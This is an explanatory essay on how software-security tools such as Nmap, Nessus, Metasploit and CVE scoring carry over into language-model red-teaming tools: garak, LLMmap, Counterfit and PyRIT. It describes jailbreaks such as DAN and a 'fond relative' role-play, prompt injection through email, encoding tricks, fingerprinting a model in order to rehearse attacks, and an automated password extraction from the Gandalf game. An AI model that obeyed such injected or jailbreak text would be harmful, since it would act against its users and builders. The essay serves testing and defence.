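# From network scanners to model scanners: software security methods in the testing of language models

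## How software security finds, names and fixes flaws

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. Companies build them into chat assistants, coding tools and customer service, and others test them for weaknesses before and after release. Many of the tools and practices used in this testing come from software security: scanners, toolkits for assembling attacks, public ID numbers for individual vulnerabilities, severity scores from 0 to 10, and reporting a vulnerability privately before publishing it. For instance, the scanner garak applies the design of a network scanner to language models.

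Security specialists developed these conventions for ordinary software over some thirty years. Each fits ordinary software for a reason, and how well it works for language models depends on whether that reason still holds for a program that may give different answers to the same question.

### Scanners and exploit frameworks

A scanner is a program that sends many prepared inputs to a target and reports which ones reveal a weakness. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released one of the first well-known scanners, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), in April 1995. It recorded which services each machine on a network offered and used a web browser to display a list of known vulnerabilities, with a tutorial on each. The list could help administrators close holes or intruders find them. The US Department of Justice made threats over the tool.

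Two years later the programmer Gordon Lyon published the scanner Nmap under the pseudonym Fyodor. *The Art of Port Scanning* (Fyodor, 1997) explained how it examines a machine from outside. A computer on the internet has 65,535 numbered ports, and a program that offers a service, such as a web server, listens on one of them. Nmap sends a port a SYN packet, the opening message of a connection. A SYN/ACK reply indicates that a program is listening there, and a reset indicates that none is. Some other tests rely on the absence of a reply. In a FIN scan, a closed port should return a reset while an open port ignores the packet, so a lost packet looks the same as an open port. Fyodor dealt with this by sending the packet again. The test was useless against some systems, such as Microsoft's, which returned a reset whether the port was open or closed.

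Since 2003, Nmap has also been able to identify the program behind an open port. Nmap's *Technique Described* explains the procedure. Nmap connects, waits about five seconds for a welcome banner, and compares any banner it receives with about 3,000 stored patterns, which can also extract a version number. If nothing matches, it sends prepared strings and compares the replies in the same way. Nmap's developers call these strings probes, a word that testers of language models use for a plugin that sends inputs designed to bring out one kind of failure.

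An administrator who knows a program's version still has to find out whether it is vulnerable. Renaud Deraison released Nessus, a scanner that checks for this, in 1998. By Deraison's account in Tenable's *Nessus turns 10!*, the first release came with 50 checks written in C. In 1999 he moved them to a small language he had created, the Nessus Attack Scripting Language (NASL), in which a check took ten lines at most. Each check was a plugin, a separate file that the scanner loads and runs. Many users disliked having to learn an unfamiliar language. Deraison defended the choice in GlobalSpec's *Nessus Network Auditing*, arguing that functions such as opening a connection are built into the interpreter, so one improvement there benefits thousands of plugins.

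Plugins can also use each other's findings. In USENIX's *Nessus* (2000), Deraison and Jordan Hrycaj counted over 500 checks and described a shared database where plugins record their findings for other plugins to read. For example, the check for a writable anonymous FTP directory runs only if an earlier check has found that the server accepts anonymous logins (Deraison and Gula, *Nessus*, 2003).

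A plugin can check for a vulnerability by attempting the attack without actually breaking in, or by reading the version number in the server's banner. The banner method avoids disrupting fragile servers, but Deraison and Gula conceded that it is more prone to false positives. Their sample report covers an Apache web server older than version 2.0.43. It rates the risk as medium, recommends an upgrade and lists the bug's public number. It also includes a warning that the finding is based only on the version number and might be false.

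An exploit framework is a toolkit in which a tester assembles attacks from interchangeable parts and runs them against a chosen target. H. D. Moore created the best-known one, Metasploit, in 2003. In Metasploit, an exploit is code that gets into a system through one particular bug, and a payload is code that runs once the exploit has succeeded, such as a command shell that gives the tester control of the machine. Metasploit now holds more than 2,000 exploits and about 600 payloads. A programmer who discovers a new way into a system can write one exploit and combine it with any payload that runs on that system.

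### Numbers, scores and disclosure

Two scanners are hard to compare if nobody can tell whether they have found the same bug. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the research organisation MITRE started in 1999, addresses this by giving publicly disclosed vulnerabilities an identifier, the CVE ID. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require the record for each ID to name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, describe the problem in prose and link to a public reference. The record should also list the fixed versions.

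CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Many are suppliers that number the bugs in their own products; others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The supplier usually gets the first chance to number a vulnerability in its product. If it declines to number one that is already public, or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE program decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another organisation to number it. The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. Suppliers and researchers dispute which failures of AI systems meet that definition.

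The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005, rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 an analyst answers four questions about the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three more ratings cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a last one covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer has a fixed weight. For an easy attack over the network that does high damage on all three counts without spreading, the arithmetic runs:

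exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 9.8. The formula has no term for the share of attempts that succeed. The closest is the rating for special conditions, which can only be low or high.

Coordinated disclosure covers the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its publication. The finder reports it privately to the supplier, the supplier develops a fix while both keep quiet, and they agree on a date for the patch and a public advisory. The CVE program's rules list these steps as common practice but do not require members to adopt such a policy. The rules do forbid making a CVE record the first public notice of a vulnerability. Disclosure can take years. The Apache foundation, whose web server is one of the most widely used, publishes the dates for each bug. Its security team received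 a report of a weakness in the server's login mechanism in March 2013, and the weakness became public in March 2018.

### An Apache bug from report to patch

A far quicker case was a flaw in version 2.4.49 of the same web server. A web server should hand out files only from certain directories. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one directory", so the server removes such sequences from a requested address before it looks for the file. A change to that step in 2.4.49 let some through, and an attacker could request files elsewhere on the machine. The request succeeded only if the usual default setting that denies access to those files was absent. If the server also ran scripts from the affected paths, the attacker could execute commands.

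According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-41773*, Ash Daulton and the cPanel security team reported the bug on 29 September 2021, and Apache's programmers fixed the source code on 1 October. As a CNA, Apache issued the ID itself. In its advisory of 5 October, archived by Openwall (2021), Apache rated the bug "important", said it affected only version 2.4.49 and warned that attackers were already using it. In *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021), published the next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged administrators to update to version 2.4.50.

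The fix was incomplete, as several researchers reported on 6 October, and Apache released version 2.4.51 the next day. The second advisory, also in the archive of Openwall (2021), has a new ID, CVE-2021-42013, and lists versions 2.4.49 and 2.4.50 as affected. The second fix came eight days after the original flaw was first reported.

Scanner and framework developers meanwhile added the bug to their collections. InfosecMatter's *Apache 2.4.49 < 2.4.50 Multiple Vulnerabilities* reproduces the text of the Nessus plugin, which relies on the version number that the server sends and does not try the attack. The same page lists a Metasploit module for both affected releases. Nobody disputed how the bug worked, but its severity rating depended on who rated it, when, and by which scheme. Vulners (2021), a database of such notices, lists the CISA alert with the same CVSS 3.1 ratings as the worked example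 above, which give a score of 9.8, and with a score of 7.5 under the older version 2. Apache's own record has no CVSS score and now rates the bug "critical".

### Five assumptions behind the chain

These steps fit together because of five assumptions, which are close enough to true for web servers that administrators seldom need to think about them.

1. The same input gives the same result. A request that reads a forbidden file from a 2.4.49 server will read it again on the next try, and on any other server with the same settings. Nmap does have to repeat packets, but the variation it corrects for lies in the network between scanner and target.

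2. The vulnerability is discrete. CNAs decide how many IDs to issue largely by asking whether a supplier could fix one problem without fixing the other. The Apache case already strains this, since the rules allow a CNA to treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind either as a new vulnerability or as the old one.

3. It belongs to identifiable versions. Apache's bug arrived with one release and left with another, so an administrator can check a number. CVE records use a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, where customers may never see a version number.

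4. A supplier can remove it. Apache needed two attempts, but both times its programmers could find the faulty code and change it. If a supplier has stopped maintaining a product, CNAs should still issue an ID, and they mark the record as unsupported.

5. A check can recognise it reliably. Version checks do err in both directions. In his account for Tenable, Deraison admitted that Nessus, when it logs in and checks a Linux vendor's packages, overlooks a program that the administrator has compiled by hand. For the Apache bug, though, a tester in doubt can send the request and see whether the forbidden file comes back.

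### Language models as targets

The input to a language model is a prompt: the text that a user types, together with any instructions that the application's builder has placed before it. The model works in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random, which is why this step has the name sampling. A setting, the temperature *T*, controls how often the draw departs from the top-scoring token. The probability of token *i* with score *z*ᵢ is

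*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model can begin its reply in only two ways, with a refusal, which has a score of 3, or with compliance, which has a score of 0. The model complies in about 0.25% of runs at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1, and 18% at 2. A tester who sends the prompt once at temperature 1 will most likely conclude that the model refuses, but one who sends it 50 times has a 91% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling, though on shared servers small rounding differences can still change a reply.

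Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a detector or a person finds that the model failed. A detector is a plugin that checks an output for the failure the probe tests for. This is harder than recognising a stolen file, because harmful advice can take any wording and a refusal may repeat the words of the request.

Developers try to prevent such output with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it judges harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, and the person who attempts it is usually the user. A user who gets a model to explain how to make a poison, for example, has not broken into anyone else's computer. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. Someone places text in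 the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's builder or user. For example, a stranger might send an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and an assistant that summarises email might carry it out. The stranger would then have someone else's data, as the Apache attacker did.

The possible repairs depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier can retrain it or tighten a classifier without the user doing anything, and sometimes without announcing a new version. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can publish a safer version, but earlier copies stay in use. Old copies of the Apache web server stay in use too, but a bug in Apache endangers the server's owner, who therefore has good reason to install the patch, while someone who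 downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the old version.

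## garak: a network scanner's design applied to language models

garak is a free scanner for language models and the applications that contain them. Leon Derczynski, an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote the first version during a sabbatical in spring 2023 and released it that June. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Red teaming, a term that security specialists took from the military, means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compared the tool with two older programs. Like Nmap, it sends messages to a target and analyses the replies. Like Metasploit, it lets outsiders add new attacks as they discover them.

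The chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains garak. Version 0.17 came out in September 2026, and version 0.18 was out by early December. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 probes, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data, false claims and attacks on AI agents, among other things. NVIDIA introduced the tool as "nmap for LLMs" at the end of 2024 but has since become more careful about the comparison. On the current page, it tells readers who know Nmap or Metasploit that garak "does somewhat similar things".

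Leon Derczynski, who applied the network scanner's design to language models, came from language research. According to NVIDIA's page *Leon Derczynski*, he has published over 100 papers on natural language processing and founded a group on its security within the field's main scholarly association. Mortensen (2025), in *Ny forskning fra ITU analyserer angreb på store sprogmodeller*, traces his interest to 2022, when he noticed people provoking the new chat models to see how they behaved under attack. Nanna Inie, one of the colleagues who studied these people with him, is also an author of the garak paper. Of the other three authors, Erick Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin worked at NVIDIA and Subho Majumdar at the company Vijil. It is unclear from these affiliations whether they had come from security.

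### The parts of the scanner

Nmap identifies a program by sending prepared strings and comparing the replies with stored patterns. garak divides the same work among several kinds of plugin.

| Part of garak | What it does | Nearest counterpart in software security |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Passes a prompt to the target and returns the reply | The network connection to a machine |
| Probe | Sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure | Nmap's prepared strings |
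| Detector | Scores each reply for that failure | Nmap's stored patterns |
| Buff | Alters prompts before they go out | A fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs |
| Harness | Runs the chosen probes and passes the replies to detectors | The scanner's core program |
| Evaluator | Turns each score into a pass or a hit | The rule for accepting a match |

Model suppliers each have their own interface, so garak needs a connector, called a generator, for each one. Nmap doesn't need generators because every machine on the internet follows the same protocols. Any function that takes text and returns text can be a target for garak, even one with no language model in it.

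Because probes and detectors are separate, many probes can share one detector for toxic language, and improving that detector improves all of them. By default the harness uses the detectors that each probe recommends. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative that runs every selected probe against every selected detector.

garak resembles Nmap more in its mechanics than in its purpose. Nmap finds out what is running on a machine. A garak user has to name the target at the start, and the scan then looks for weaknesses in it, as Nessus does in network security.

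### One probe from prompt to report

One group of probes tests for package hallucination. Code often imports packages, which are ready-made libraries that an installer downloads from a public registry. A model that writes code sometimes imports a package that does not exist but has a plausible name. Usually the program fails to run. However, as *Importing Phantoms* (2025) explains, registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) let almost anybody claim an unused name. An attacker can upload malicious code under the invented name and wait for the model to recommend it again. Attackers can find such names easily because few organisations can afford to train their own models, so attackers and victims tend to use the same ones. The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023. He tested it by uploading an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models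 had made up.

To scan a model for this, the tester names the target and the probe on the command line. The harness loads the Python version of the probe, which specifies the detector to use. The probe then sends prompts meant to produce Python code, each five times by default (ten in 2024). According to garak's *FAQ*, the repetition allows for random variation between replies.

The detector checks whether the packages that each reply imports exist. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues described it as looking names up in registries such as PyPI during the scan. The current version compares them with Python's standard library and a saved list of PyPI's packages, which by default dates from 31 October 2024. Using a saved list makes the check repeatable, but the list goes out of date. With the default list, the detector flags a genuine package that first appeared in 2025, and garak's developers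 warn of such false positives. They also warn that the detector accepts an invented name if somebody, possibly an attacker, registered it before the list's date, because it checks only whether a package existed then, not whether it is safe.

Detectors score each reply from 0 to 1. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the default evaluator counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit. garak's *Reporting* describes the three files a run produces. The first records every attempt, with the prompt, the replies and the scores. The second, the hit log, contains only the attempts that counted as failures. The third is a summary to read in a web browser. A tester who doubts a result can look up the reply and judge it themselves.

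The attack success rate for a probe is the share of all replies that count as hits. In *Reporting*, the developers point out that this can understate the risk, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. garak therefore also computes, for each prompt, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is a hit. If a prompt received *n* replies and *c* of them were hits, then

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

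where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose one reply in five imports an invented package. Then hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these figures over all prompts. For the Apache bug, a single request was enough.

### What came along from security

The simplest detectors look for fixed strings, as early antivirus programs did. A well-known family of jailbreaks tells the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who has no restrictions. The matching detector searches the reply for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that, like antivirus signatures, such a detector finds one known problem and misses anything new. For failures such as toxic language, garak uses classifiers, small models trained to recognise them. These classifiers also make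 mistakes, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers now measure them against labelled examples.

Another probe uses the EICAR string, a harmless line of text that antivirus programs treat as a virus so that users can check their protection. garak tests whether the target can be made to output the string. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures, lists this probe under information leaks and adversarial examples. A model that outputs the string has done no damage, but the test, like the antivirus one, is safe to run and its result is easy to check.

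garak's buffs, which alter prompts, come from fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it. The buffs put a prompt in lower case, paraphrase it, translate it into another language and back, or encode it, for instance in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. Derczynski and colleagues noted that fuzzing takes knowledge of the subject in both software security and language model testing. Random changes to a file can crash a program that reads it, but for language models the useful changes are mostly ones that keep the meaning.

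garak most closely resembles Metasploit in how attacks get into its collection. Security researchers often publish a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates an attack. Researchers who discovered jailbreaks had been posting prompts on social media or publishing code that worked only in their own experiments. A garak contributor turns the attack into a short Python class that anyone can run against any supported target. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to state what the probe is trying to do and to link to a source, preferably an academic paper, otherwise a blog post, or failing that, a social media post.

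### The attack generator

Most of garak's original probes sent a fixed list of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues considered this brittle because developers can train their models on any list that becomes public, so they added a probe that generates prompts in response to the target's output.

To build it, they took records, published by the AI company Anthropic, of people trying to provoke a chat model. A classifier picked out the conversations in which the model eventually said something toxic. From these they extracted pairs of a model reply and the person's next message, leaving out the toxic reply itself. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate the people in these conversations by producing their next message when given the chat model's reply.

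The test paired GPT-2 with each of seven models in conversations of five exchanges, and the same classifier classified the replies as toxic or not.

| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

These models are years out of date, and the table is now useful mainly as a record of the method. Even at the time, it could support only rough comparisons. The paper gives the number of conversations per model as ten in one place and twenty in another. Twenty is more likely, because ten conversations would yield 50 replies, too few to produce a rate of 1.0%. In that case, GPT-3.5 gave about one toxic reply and GPT-4 about three, which is too small a difference to rank them. The gap between either of them and OPT is far larger. Each target also received different prompts,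 depending on what it had just said, which makes the rates harder to compare.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that the generator was basic and read only the target's latest reply. The Anthropic data was stale because developers had already used it to train models against toxicity. The team planned to add material from garak's own logs, so that attacks that worked on one model could help train the generator for the next. During the tests, a safeguard in Cohere's interface rejected so many of the toxic prompts that the team could not get full results for Cohere's model.

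### Does a failure need a policy?

Derczynski and colleagues wrote that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode", where a policy means the intentions of whoever builds the application. Most of garak's probes cannot check this condition. The paper's argument builds on a claim by researchers at OpenAI that attacks arise from a conflict, for example when a user tries to override the builder's instructions. If the builder has no instructions on a subject, a user who gets the model to discuss it has not overridden anything. Derczynski and colleagues concluded that getting offensive text out of such a model "may be bad form" but is not a security issue.

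Software security has a similar idea, since the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability also refers to breaches of a security policy. The owner of a web server seldom has to write down that strangers may not read the machine's private files, because hardly anyone wants them to. People differ much more in what they want from a language model.

Whether a hit is a security problem depends on the application, as the paper's own examples show. Derczynski and colleagues scanned a version of GPT-3.5 and printed a few of the 11,426 entries in the hit log. In one, the prompt was a request for C++ code to read an encrypted system password file. The detector counted the model's answer as help with malware because it looks for any code at all, but the same answer might be acceptable from an assistant for system administrators. In another, the prompt was a request to decode a scrambled sentence, a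 line from a pop song, and the model decoded it. That hit matters if the application relies on a filter that an attacker could get past by scrambling a forbidden instruction. Otherwise the model has only done what the user asked. In a third, the model wrongly answered that 7253 is not a prime number, an error that few people would call a security problem in a retailer's chatbot.

Package hallucination is harder to fit into the argument, because a programmer who installs malware after a model made up a package name has suffered harm whether or not the builder had a policy about packages. It is reasonable to say that every builder of a coding assistant has an unwritten policy against recommending packages that do not exist, but this weakens the condition, since Derczynski and colleagues had asked for documentation or other explicit knowledge of what the builder intends. Still, a hit counts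 as a failure only relative to what somebody with a stake in the system wants from it, which the tester has to specify because the scanner cannot.

The developers have since tried to bring policy into the tool. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature that was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026. The feature separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour that the attack is meant to produce, much as Metasploit separates exploits from payloads. For example, one technique asks the model to play a fond relative who used to recite something at bedtime. A tester can combine this technique with a request for Windows activation codes or any other intent on a long list.

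In this feature, though, "policy" also means what the model does when somebody simply asks, without any attack. If a model hands out activation codes on request, that is its policy. This is a useful control, because a jailbreak has achieved nothing if the plain question would have worked too. But it doesn't show whether the builder approves of the behaviour. A tester can check that by listing which behaviours should be allowed and comparing the list with what the scan observed. This comparison comes much closer to the condition of 2024, but it depends on the tester writing the list.

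### Pass rates as grades

Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, a fixed test whose scores allow people to compare models. Users choose their own probes and settings, so two scans may have little in common, and a failure that matters in one application may be irrelevant in another. They also argued that public tests become less useful over time, because once developers train against a set of prompts, scores rise while the prompts represent less and less of what real attackers do.

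Another problem is that a better pass rate does not necessarily mean a safer model, because a model can pass some probes through incompetence. The encoding probes, for example, check whether a model will decode hidden text and repeat it. On its page about garak, NVIDIA compares ChatGPT with an older, weaker GPT-3 model and finds ChatGPT "much more susceptible". The older model failed with only two of the encodings, probably because it could not decode the others.

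According to garak's *Calibration*, the tool compares each pass rate with those of a selection of recent models and reports how many standard deviations the target lies above or below their average. A model can do well by this measure and still fail often, if the other models do too. garak then converts both the pass rate and the comparison into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), on a scale borrowed from DEFCON, the US military's alert levels.

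A user can even get one number for the whole scan. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* gives the procedure:

1. For each pair of probe and detector, take the lower of the two grades.
2. Sort the pairs into two tiers by the importance of the probe, leaving out the least important probes.
3. Calculate the harmonic mean of each tier, an average that low values pull down strongly.
4. Average the two tiers, giving the first twice the weight of the second.

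If the first tier has grades of 5, 5 and 1, its harmonic mean is 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) ≈ 2.14, where an ordinary average would be 3.67. If the second tier has a mean of 4, the final score is (2 × 2.14 + 4) / 3, or about 2.8. One bad failure therefore lowers the score a lot, as the developers intended. They tell users to use the score only when they absolutely must have a single number, and call relying on it instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions". Scores are comparable only between scans with the same version and settings, and tend to get worse with newer versions of garak. In the *FAQ*, the developers' answer to whether the results have scientific validity begins with "No". They explain that a higher pass rate on a given probe is better, but that scores from different probes do not share a scale.

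Users may not fully heed this. Khoma, Sabodashko and colleagues, in *Investigation of vulnerabilities in large language models using an automated testing system*, built a testing system on garak and used it to compare several well-known models. NVIDIA distributes garak as a ready-made component of NeMo Evaluator, its product for evaluating models. Derczynski has also encouraged the use of scores. In the IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models*, from September 2024, he said that producers of language models "should strive for a good score with security assessment tools". He was talking about raising the "security poverty line", the minimum protection that every system should have. A score makes sense for that purpose, because a model that fails hundreds of well-known attacks clearly needs work, but it is a mistake to read a high score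 as evidence of safety.

Derczynski and colleagues wrote that the vulnerabilities of language models are an open class, and that nobody can know the full set even for a single model. Nmap can try every port on a machine, but no scan can try every prompt. Nessus also misses vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet, so a clean report never proved that a server was secure, but a Nessus plugin can at least determine whether a server has one particular bug. A clean result from a garak probe does not rule out even the specific weakness it tests for, because a different wording might succeed, or the same wording on another try. A model that fails on 45% of attempts at a prompt will still give five harmless replies in a row about one time in twenty.

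### LLMmap: identifying an unknown model

Nmap's original job, finding out what is running on a machine, also has a counterpart for language models. LLMmap, a tool named after Nmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), identifies the model behind an application from its answers to eight questions. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Asking a language model what it is corresponds to reading a server's banner, but it works badly. Only one of the tested models could give its exact version. Others gave a wrong name, often because their developers had trained them on the output of another company's model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, gave its name as GPT-4. The builder of an application can also instruct the model to use a false name. Wrong answers are still useful if they are consistent, because a model that gives its name as GPT-4 in the same way as Phi-3-mini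 is probably Phi-3-mini.

Nmap can also recognise an operating system by its reactions to malformed packets. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions with a similar effect. They asked for bomb-making instructions, since each model has its own way of refusing, and mixed several languages in one sentence to see which one the model would answer in. A good question has to meet two requirements. The answers should differ as much as possible between model versions *v* and *v*′, which means a high value of

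E[ *d*( LLM*ᵥ*(*q*), LLM*ᵥ*′(*q*) ) ]

where *q* is the question, *d* measures how different two answers are, and E is the average over pairs of versions. The answers of a single version should also stay similar when the builder's instructions or the temperature change, so the same kind of average, taken over pairs of settings, should be low. The team collected about 50 candidates and searched for a combination that worked well together. Some questions that were nearly useless alone improved the set.

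Nmap's stored patterns work only if a system answers in much the same way each time. Language models do not, so Pasquini and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a model from its eight answers. They trained it on many simulated applications, varying the temperature, the builder's instructions (60 versions) and other settings. A second version of the network turns the answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, which is matched to the nearest one in a database. Users can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining the network, much as Nmap's users contribute fingerprints of new systems. The team tested only applications it had built, so accuracy on real products could be lower.

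A web server's version number lets an attacker look up known bugs, whereas knowing which model an application uses lets the attacker practise elsewhere before attacking it. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can download a copy, develop an attack in private and then use it against the application, as Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated with a prompt injection. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can practise on the supplier's own interface, where the application's owner will not notice the failed attempts.

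## Counterfit and PyRIT: exploit frameworks for AI systems

An attacker who knows which model an application uses still has to build an attack that works on it. In network security, testers do this with an exploit framework such as Metasploit. Microsoft has built two such frameworks for AI systems. It released Counterfit in May 2021 for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and PyRIT in February 2024 for models that generate text, images or sound.

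### Counterfit

Microsoft's AI red team started with scripts that each attacked one model, then turned them into a general tool that could attack many AI systems. In a Microsoft survey of 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

Researchers had published many attacks on classifiers, and libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack had collected them. Microsoft's Counterfit made these libraries available from one command line, with workflows and terms like those of Metasploit, which security professionals already knew.

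*Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows how closely Counterfit resembles Metasploit, which also has the commands "use", "show options", "set" and "run". The blogger had a classifier that recognised pictures of huskies, and it correctly gave a plush rabbit a score of only 2%. He picked an attack with "use", listed its settings with "show options" and started it with "run". He could have changed the settings with "set".

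The attack, HopSkipJump, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's decision. If *x* is the original image and *f*(*x*) is its label, the attack searches for an image *x*′ that

minimises ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel differences. The attack starts from an image that already gets a different label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. Then it sends the classifier many slightly altered copies to work out which way to move next. By default it repeats this up to 50 times. It needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works on a model behind a web interface. In the blogger's test it produced a husky-like result for the classifier, but visibly distorted the picture of the rabbit.

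Counterfit adopted Metasploit's console and its separation of attacks from targets. It has no real counterpart to the payload, because once a classifier has given the wrong label there is nothing left to run. A Counterfit attack has to suit the target's type of data, much as a Metasploit payload has to suit the target's operating system. HopSkipJump, for example, works on images and tables but not on text, according to Microsoft's *Counterfit*, the tool's public code page.

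A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing the label before and after. Only a person can decide whether an altered picture of a rabbit still looks like a rabbit, but the pixel difference gives a rough measure. In this respect, classifiers suit an exploit framework better than chat models do.

Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) reported heavy downloads of Counterfit by December 2021. Development later stopped or slowed. In March 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the code as October 2023.

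### The parts of PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, also began as scripts, which the red team wrote in 2022 when it started testing generative models. In the release announcement, Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit did not meet its needs for these models. Testers now had to look for offensive or false content as well as security failures, and the same attack could give a different result each time. They also had to test many kinds of product, from bare models to assistants with access to other software. Testing for even one kind of harm in one chat window took many attempts with several strategies.

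Metasploit's influence is less explicit in PyRIT than in Counterfit. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool with garak and with toolkits for building AI applications, but not with Metasploit. PyRIT is a Python library, so testers write short scripts instead of typing commands into a console. But its design is closer than Counterfit's to that of an exploit framework, because testers assemble each attack from interchangeable parts.

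| Part of PyRIT | What it does | Nearest part of Metasploit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Connects PyRIT to whatever receives the prompt | The address of the target machine |
| Dataset | Supplies requests, and jailbreak templates with a blank for the request | Payload (the request) and part of the exploit (the template) |
| Converter | Rewrites a prompt before PyRIT sends it | Encoder |
| Attack strategy | Chooses what to send next and when to stop | Exploit |
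| Scorer | Rates the reply | None |
| Memory | Stores every message and score | Session |

A target can be a hosted model or one on the tester's own computer. It can also be an email inbox or a web page where an assistant might read a prompt injection. Attack strategies, called orchestrators in the 2024 paper, range from sending a list of prompts once to running a conversation in which several models plan and refine the attack.

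A tester can combine any template with any request, as in Metasploit. However, a Metasploit exploit works on the software versions that contain a specific bug, while a jailbreak template relies on a tendency that many models share to different degrees. A Metasploit payload also runs only after the exploit has succeeded, whereas a model receives the template and the request as one text. The model may therefore comply when a template contains a mild request but refuse when the same template contains a worse one.

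A Metasploit encoder rewrites a payload, for instance to remove characters that would break it in transit, and attaches a small decoder that restores it exactly. PyRIT's converters can put a prompt into Morse code or base64, place it in a picture, turn it into speech, or have another language model translate or rephrase it. The target usually has to interpret the result without a decoder. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advised against trying advanced encodings on small models, which often cannot read them. A language model may also rephrase the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so PyRIT's memory keeps both the original prompt and the converted one.

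A Metasploit session is an open connection to a machine that the tester has broken into and can run commands on. PyRIT's memory lets an attack build on earlier replies and lets colleagues study the conversation later, but it gives no control over the target model, which may comply with one request and refuse the next.

The biggest difference between PyRIT and Metasploit is the scorer. A Metasploit user who has opened a command shell on another machine can confirm that the attack worked by typing a command and seeing the machine run it. A PyRIT attack on a chat model produces text, and a person or a program has to decide whether that text is a failure. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or a language model with written instructions, and it can return true or false, a rating or a category.

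### A test with a secret word

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game from the company Lakera. A chatbot guards a password, and the player tries to get it to reveal the password. There are ten levels, each with more defences than the last. The test harms nobody, and it uses most of PyRIT's parts:

1. The tester gives the goal to an attacker model, in this case GPT-4o.
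2. The attacker model writes a message, and PyRIT sends it to Gandalf.
3. A scorer, which is also a language model, reads the reply and answers true or false to the question of whether it contains a password.
4. If the answer is false, the attacker model reads the stored conversation and writes another message. The loop ends when the scorer answers true or the conversation reaches a set number of turns.

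Gandalf kept no record of earlier messages, so only the attacker's side could build on them. PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels.

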